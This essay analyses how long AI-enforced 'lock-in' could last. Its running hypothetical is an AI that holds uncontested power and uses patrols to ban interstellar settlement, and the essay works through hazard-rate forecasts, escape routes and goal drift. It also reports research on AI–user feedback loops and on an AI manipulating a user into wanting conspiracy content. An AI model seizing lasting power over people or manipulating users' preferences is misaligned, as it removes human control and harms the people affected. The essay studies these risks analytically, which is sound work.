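Suppose there are 100 users and both levels of trust are 0.2. The product is 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4, so the AI's earlier confidence counts four times as much each time it passes through the users and back. After ten such loops, it counts about a million times as much. New measurements have almost no effect, and the group becomes more and more certain of an answer that depends largely on its earliest errors. If both levels of trust are 0.05, the product is 0.25, and early errors soon fade.

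With 100 users, both levels of trust need only be slightly above 0.1 to cross the threshold. Qiu and colleagues call this a fairly weak condition, but they note that people tend to trust each individual less as a group grows. If the AI gives each of the 100 users a weight of 0.01, the product equals λ₂. The group then crosses the threshold only if users trust the AI more than its stated confidence warrants, so a large population doesn't make false belief inevitable.

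Qiu and colleagues describe lock-in as irreversible, but in their model it lasts only while trust stays high. If users' trust in the AI later dropped enough to bring the product below 1, the old error would fade and new measurements would eventually correct it. But users may see no reason to trust the AI less, since it and all the other users appear to agree with them.

A peace-seeking AI could end up in this position under the ban without any change in its goal. Suppose the yearly chance of war is really 0.2%, and the AI would lift the ban if it believed the chance was below 0.5%. If the AI and the inhabitants have convinced one another that the chance is 2%, the AI will keep the ban, and the inhabitants will probably vote to keep it too.

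### Evidence for the feedback loop

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process in ordinary language. GPT-4.1-Nano played 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, as well as an authority that summarised their views and reported back to them. The four topics included population decline and the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg. On each topic, the group's opinions converged at about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the run about Ginsburg, opinions were split at first but extremely concentrated after 200 rounds.

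These simulations don't show that real people would behave the same way. The researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority, and none of them received new evidence from outside. The same small model played every part, so some of the agreement may also reflect that model's biases.

The researchers looked for signs of the loop among real users in WildChat, a collection of nearly 840,000 conversations that about 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. They arranged the concepts in the conversations into a tree and measured how far apart pairs of concepts tended to be. They focused on concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

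Diversity fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5-turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model, as the researchers had predicted. When they followed the most active 1% of users and allowed for other differences, all six versions of the analysis pointed to a loss of diversity after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

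Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary, and something else might have changed around the time of the updates. The evidence also concerns what people discussed, which may not match what they believed. People might ask about fewer moral questions without agreeing more about the answers, and even if they did agree more, a group can agree on something true. A randomised experiment that changed what a chatbot told some of its users would be a better test.

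The loop might also be weaker in practice than in the model, because people check facts and AI systems can learn some things from sources other than human opinion. Qiu and colleagues do not settle how much this would counteract the feedback.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) had already described a smaller version, which they call "reward lock-in", in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their example, an AI can turn a user called Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him certain material. He then wants to see more of it, though in his ordinary state he would want never to see it.

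Suppose Bob already believes in conspiracies when the AI learns his preferences, and developers train it to satisfy those preferences from then on. If he later loses interest by chance, the AI will try to draw him back, although he no longer wants it to. Regularly retraining the AI on his current preferences may not help, because while Bob still believes in conspiracies, he will say each time that he wants to see more of them.

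## Forecasting how long a state will last

A ban on interstellar settlement that has a 99% chance of surviving each century would look secure to anyone living under it, but it is almost certain to end within a million years. The chance that a state ends in the next period, given that it has lasted so far, is its *hazard rate*. If the ban's hazard rate is always *h* per century, its chance of lasting 10,000 centuries is

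(1 − *h*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰

At a hazard rate of 1% per century, the ban has about a 2 in 10⁴⁴ chance of lasting a million years, and it will probably end within the first 7,000. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the hazard rate would have to be about 0.007% per century. For a 95% chance, it would have to be about 1 in 195,000 per century.

The AI's patrols would have to be extremely reliable to keep the risk that low. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's output could send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to all the other galaxies. Each could carry an AGI and robots able to build an industrial base. A single launch would therefore take little energy. If people make 1,000 attempts a century and one success ends the ban, the ban has even odds of lasting only if each attempt has less than about a 1 in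 14 million chance of getting through.

The hazard rate may also change over time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that AI could drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years. If regimes usually fall because of new technology, a ban imposed in that decade might face a century's worth of risk in ten years, and much less once there was little left to invent. If its risk of ending were 10% in the first decade and one in a million per century afterwards, the ban would have about an 89% chance of lasting a million years. A regime that used each period of security to arrange a longer one would also face a falling hazard rate.

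### When nobody knows the rate

Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that the hazard rate is 1% per century, and gives the remaining 10% to a rate of one in a million per century. At the lower rate, the ban has a 99% chance of lasting a million years. The overall forecast is

0.9 × (2 × 10⁻⁴⁴) + 0.1 × 0.99 ≈ 10%

Nearly all of this comes from the low-rate case. A forecaster should average the chances of survival, not the rates. Averaging the two rates first would give 0.9% per century, and would wrongly put the ban's chance of lasting at about 5 in 10⁴⁰.

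The forecast hardly depends on the higher rate. It would still be about 10% if that rate were 0.2% per century instead of 1%, but it would double if the forecaster's credence in the lower rate doubled. Anyone trying to improve the forecast should therefore concentrate on whether a ban can be that stable, and whether this one is.

The ban's survival is evidence for the lower rate, but this evidence accumulates slowly. After one century, the forecaster's credence in the lower rate should rise from 10% to about 10.1%. After 10,000 years it should be about 23%, and after 50,000 years about 94%. By then, the forecaster's estimate of the risk in the next century will have dropped from 0.9% to less than 0.06%, even though the true rate has never changed.

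### Exits that nobody uses

An exit option raises the ban's hazard rate only by the chance that somebody successfully uses it. Suppose the patrols have a 0.01% chance of failing each century, and the AI has no transmitter to recall them. The ban then has about a 37% chance of lasting a million years. If the AI gets a transmitter but has only a one in a million chance of using it each century, the ban's chance of lasting that long drops to about 36%. If the chance of use is 0.1% per century, it drops to about 1 in 60,000.

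In the last two cases, the AI has the same transmitter and is equally able to use it. To forecast how long the ban will last, we need to know what might lead the AI to send the order and how often that is likely to happen, not just that it could send it.

An unused option can still affect the forecast indirectly. If the inhabitants think the AI might relent, they may write petitions instead of organising a mass escape. Giving the AI a transmitter could then make the ban last longer, by reducing the chance of a successful escape more than it raises the chance that the AI changes its mind.

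### Power, goals and means

A forecast for a state that an agent maintains is easier to check if it has separate parts. The AI will maintain the ban for a million years if it keeps its power, keeps its goals, and still finds the ban the best means of achieving them. The chance of all three is

*P*(keeps power) × *P*(keeps goals, given power) × *P*(ban is still best, given both)

Multiplying illustrative probabilities of 80%, 90% and 50% gives 36%. The 80% implies that the AI's risk of losing power averages only about 1 in 45,000 per century, so it is less cautious than it may look.

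The second and third chances have to be conditional, because the parts may depend on one another. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the world stays dangerous. In a dangerous world, the ban remains the best means, but the AI has only a 60% chance of keeping power. In a safe world, the AI is certain to keep power but no longer needs the ban. Overall, the AI has an 80% chance of keeping power. But the world is dangerous in only 37.5% of the cases where it keeps power, so the product is 27% instead of 36%.

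The ban could also survive if the AI loses power or changes its goals. In the original calculation, there is a 20% chance that the AI loses power, an 8% chance that it keeps power but changes its goals, and a 36% chance that it keeps its power and goals but lifts the ban. If a successor would have a 10% chance of maintaining the ban, that adds 2 percentage points. If an AI with new goals would have a 50% chance of doing so, that adds another 4, bringing the ban's total chance of surviving to 42%. The state "nobody lives beyond the solar system" is more likely to last than the ban, since people might choose to stay even after the AI lets them leave.

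The evidence is much better for some parts of the forecast than for others. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* describes its arguments about preserving information and preventing disruption as solid. It is less certain about whether designers could give AIs the intended goals and keep those goals from drifting, because it can't rule out every source of drift. The third part depends on the state. For a peace-seeking AI, it depends on whether the danger from colonies falls far enough to make the ban pointless, as in the earlier case where the ban ended in year 14.

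### How long a difference lasts

Someone deciding whether to oppose the ban needs to know how long the world would stay different if they succeeded. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney models how such differences fade. He compares spending a million dollars on public health programmes in poor countries, which would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life, with spending it to slightly reduce the risk that civilisation ends within the next thousand years.

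If the second option makes a difference, that difference lasts until the first "exogenous nullifying event". This could be a later catastrophe that destroys the civilisation the money saved. It could also be the arrival of a new civilisation where there would otherwise have been none. After either event, the state of the world no longer depends on how anyone spent the money. The expected value of reducing the risk is

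*p* × ∫ [*v*ₑ + *v*ₛ × *n*(*st*)] × *e*^(−*rt*) d*t*

where *t* runs from a thousand years from now until the last stars burn out, about 10¹⁴ years later. The rate *r* is the expected number of nullifying events per year, so *e*^(−*rt*) is the chance that none has happened by time *t*. Tarsney's main calculation uses these values for the rest:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Increase in the chance that civilisation survives the next thousand years | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
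| *v*ₑ | Value of civilisation on Earth, per year | 6 billion years of healthy life |
| *v*ₛ | Value of each settled star, per year | 300 million years of healthy life |
| *s* | Speed at which settlement spreads | A tenth of the speed of light |
| *n*(*st*) | Number of stars that settlers have reached by time *t* | Grows roughly with the cube of time |

Tarsney estimates *p* by assuming that everyone on Earth, working on nothing else for a thousand years, could raise the chance of survival by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour. He considers this estimate far too pessimistic, but uses it to test whether the case for helping the distant future holds under unfavourable assumptions.

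With these values, reducing the risk is better than public health spending if *r* is below about 0.000135 per year. If people never leave the solar system, the second term in the brackets disappears, and Tarsney stops counting after 500 million years. Then *r* has to be below about 0.000000012 per year, or 1 in 83 million.

The first threshold is about 1.3% per century. At that rate, a difference lasts about 7,400 years on average and has practically no chance of lasting a million. Making the difference can still be worthwhile, because settlement would spread so quickly that even a few tens of thousands of years would have great value. The result is very sensitive to the rate, *r*. At 1 in 10,000 per year, reducing the risk is worth about 3 times as much as the health spending, and at 1 in 100,000 it is worth about 33,000 times as much.

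Tarsney finds that uncertainty about the rate strengthens the case for reducing the risk. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that people will settle space and, if they do, a 1 in 1,000 chance that *r* is at most one in a million per year. Those two chances alone make reducing the risk worth at least 47 times as much as the health spending. He is uneasy about this result because it could lead people to base decisions on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs.

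A state can last much longer than the difference someone makes by causing it. Suppose the ban has a hazard rate of 0.001% per century, and so about a 90% chance of lasting a million years. But if people prevent it, there is a 1% chance each century that someone else will impose a similar ban. Preventing the first ban then makes a difference for only about 10,000 years on average. *r* therefore has to include both the rate at which the ban would end and the rate at which someone else would impose a similar one if it were prevented.

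Tarsney's model may also underestimate how long the effects of a ban last. In the model, one nullifying event removes the whole difference the ban made. But if the AI lifts the ban after 10,000 years, settlers who travel at a tenth of the speed of light will start a thousand light years behind where they could have been, and they might never catch up.

Tarsney suspects that *r* is higher for changes to institutions and values than for extinction, because people could more easily undo such changes or achieve them later anyway. MacAskill doubts that the difference is so large. He thinks another species might rebuild civilisation after human extinction, and that even if no intelligent species evolved here again, there is about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe. If those other civilisations would be as good as ours, preventing human extinction might be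 worth about 75% less than it first appears. He also thinks AI could make institutions and values last far longer than they have so far. Both could be right if changes to institutions have short-lived effects until somebody can build an AI to enforce them.

### What the published estimates are about

MacAskill forecasts that the variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century, which is different from a one in three chance of lock-in. Suppose the future will be either good or bad, with even odds. Events this century might have a one in three chance of settling which it will be, and otherwise change nothing. Or they might be certain to move the chance of a good future to either 79% or 21%. The expected variance falls by a third in both cases. If "locked in" requires 95% confidence, the chance of lock-in this century is one third in the first case and zero in the second.

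*AGI and Lock-in* estimates whether a society could be stable for a trillion years, leaving aside encounters with aliens. Finnveden and colleagues think it is more likely than not that this is possible, and that their arguments justify a credence of at least 20%. If there were a 20% chance that it is possible, a 10% chance that someone would then create such a society, and a 1% chance that the society would ban interstellar settlement, the chance of a trillion-year ban would be 0.02%.

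They are more confident that a society could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could do so by giving up economic growth and technological progress. The running example requires stability on a timescale much closer to that than to a trillion years. An even chance of lasting a trillion years requires a hazard rate of about 1 in 14 billion per century, one-millionth of the rate required for an even chance of lasting a million years.

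Other forecasts concern when AGI will arrive. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that in February 2025 the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus for the first general AI system was mid-2030. By July 2026, Metaculus's list of questions on AGI showed October 2032. These forecasts help estimate when someone might first be able to impose an AI-enforced ban, but they are almost no help in estimating how long it would last.

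### Whether competition would stop

The forecasts for the ban start with an AI that has uncontested power, but Robin Hanson doubts that such power is likely to emerge. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky responds to an objection, made on Hanson's blog *Overcoming Bias*, that societies would keep competing after advanced AI arrived. On this view, populations would grow until the world was full of beings that all had to work constantly to survive.

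Karnofsky accepts that competition might continue, but suggests several ways it could stop. The first group to automate scientific research might turn a head start of a few months into a technological lead equivalent to several centuries. The major powers might foresee this and agree to divide up the galaxy. Or space settlements might be so much easier to defend than to attack that nobody attacks them.

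In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson argues that immortality doesn't lead to a takeover, since bacteria compete even though people thought until recently that individual bacteria were immortal. He thinks a permanent takeover might happen only through "foom", in which a single AI quickly becomes far more capable than all of humanity, and he is sceptical of that scenario. He adds that any power that did take over would face alien competitors in roughly a billion years. Competition that late is a serious problem for a trillion-year forecast, but it hardly matters for a ban lasting a million years.

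Hanson's objection to a takeover mainly lowers the chance that a ban like this ever starts, and has less bearing on how long the ban would last once an AI had all the power. He also sees a danger in trying to stop bad values from winning through competition. A central authority strong enough to limit competition might lock in its own values, and he expects values to converge much faster under such an authority than without one.

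Finnveden's group and Karnofsky both give a reason to expect some kind of lock-in eventually: a society that keeps changing has repeated chances to enter a permanent state, and once it enters one, it stays there. If the chance were 0.1% each century, the probability of lock-in within a million years would exceed 99.99%. But the chance might fall over time, and we can't infer from this argument which state to expect. It could, for example, be one that permanently guarantees the freedom to leave the solar system.

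The chance of lock-in depends heavily on how the term is defined. Karnofsky describes three kinds of long-run future and, for illustration, supposes that they are equally likely. In the first, governments permanently fix whatever features of society they choose; in the second, competition continues, with largely predictable results; and in the third, important and unpredictable changes continue. The chance of lock-in is then one third if it means that somebody has permanently fixed society's main features, or two thirds if it means that the long-run outcome is predictable. It could be 100% if people preserve the third kind of future by permanently enforcing diversity, because that rule would itself be a lasting state.

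### One ban, three questions

A forecasting question needs precise conditions for when the answer is yes. Three people who each want to know whether the ban is locked in might ask:

1. In year 10, does every actor, including the AI and any group of inhabitants, have less than a 1% chance of ending the ban within a century at a cost it could pay?
2. In year 10, do observers who know the AI's design and policy give at least a 95% chance to one particular outcome in year 1,000,000, having given no outcome more than 50% before the AI took power? The possible outcomes are free settlement, settlement by permit, a few nearby colonies, and no settlement.
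3. Does the ban stay in force without a break until year 1,000,000?

The first question follows the ability definition, the second follows the prediction definition, and the third asks only whether the state persists. Suppose a forecaster considers four possible futures and gives each the chance in the last column:

| What happens | No exit? | Predictable? | Persists? | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
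| The AI wants the ban for its own sake. Observers are 97% sure that it will never lift the ban, and it never does. | No | Yes | Yes | 40% |
| The AI wants peace. Observers are sure that it will lift the ban in year 14 and allow free settlement from then on, which it does. | No | Yes | No | 30% |
| The AI has destroyed itself, and nobody can recall or defeat its patrols. Observers give them even odds of lasting a million years, but they break down in year 300,000. | Yes | No | No | 20% |
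| The AI will lift the ban if a certain random event occurs. Observers give the ban a 10% chance of lasting a million years, and it does. | No | No | Yes | 10% |

The forecaster should answer 20% to the first question, 70% to the second and 50% to the third. If three newspapers each reported a different one of these figures as the chance that the ban is "locked in", readers might think that experts disagreed, even though all three figures came from one forecaster with one set of beliefs.

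Answering the second question with only "yes" can mislead people. In the second future, someone who wanted to leave might give up after hearing only that the future was locked in, even though the AI was going to let everyone go four years later.

The first question also depends heavily on whom it counts. If it counted only the inhabitants, who can't end the ban themselves in any of the four futures, the answer would be yes in all four, and the forecaster's probability would rise from 20% to 100%.

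### What people could learn within decades

The third question won't have a final answer for a million years unless the ban ends first. Asking whether the ban will still exist in year 50 doesn't help much. A forecaster who expected a hazard rate of 1% per century would give it a 99.5% chance, and another who expected a rate of one in a million would give it almost 100%. The result would very rarely show which of them was right.

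If the ban survives its first fifty years, that alone rules out only hazard rates above about 6% per year, at 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above 0.007% per century at the same confidence level would take about 4.3 million years. Engineers might get more evidence by simulating the AI. If they ran 10,000 copies for 430 simulated years each and none ended the ban, they would have 4.3 million years of evidence. But this evidence would count only if the simulations included the real threats and the AI didn't become more likely to change its mind as it got older.

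Forecasters could also study how the ban might fail. Suppose a ship can escape only if three safeguards all fail, and tests show that each fails once in a thousand attempts. If the failures are independent, 1,000 escape attempts a century produce a hazard rate of about one in a million per century. But if a shared fault disables all three safeguards once in a million attempts, the hazard rate is about 0.1% per century, and the ban will almost certainly end. A forecaster would learn much more from a near miss in which two safeguards failed for the same reason than from another decade without incident.

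To answer the first question, people can look for exits directly by checking whether the AI has a working transmitter, whether anyone else holds a stop code, and how many ships the patrols can handle at once. A single successful escape might show that the inhabitants have a way out, but failed attempts are weaker evidence that no way out exists. It would take about 300 comparable failures in a row to show, at the same confidence level, that each attempt had less than a 1% chance of succeeding.

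The second question depends more on the AI's goals and reasoning. Engineers could test whether the strongest known arguments for lifting the ban persuade any copies of the AI. Tests of goal drift would also help if they resembled the AI's actual work. If the AI's goal is peace, whether colonies are becoming more or less dangerous could matter as much as the goal itself. Several teams should forecast separately so that they don't reinforce one another's mistakes.

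Before anyone builds such an AI, the most useful evidence would be about whether a ban could start at all. If one country gained a decisive lead in AI, Hanson's main objection would weaken. If several countries stayed about equally strong, a ban would probably need an AI-enforced treaty of the kind MacAskill describes. Each country would have to be able to check the others' AIs, so progress in understanding how AI systems work would make a lasting ban easier to establish and to predict.
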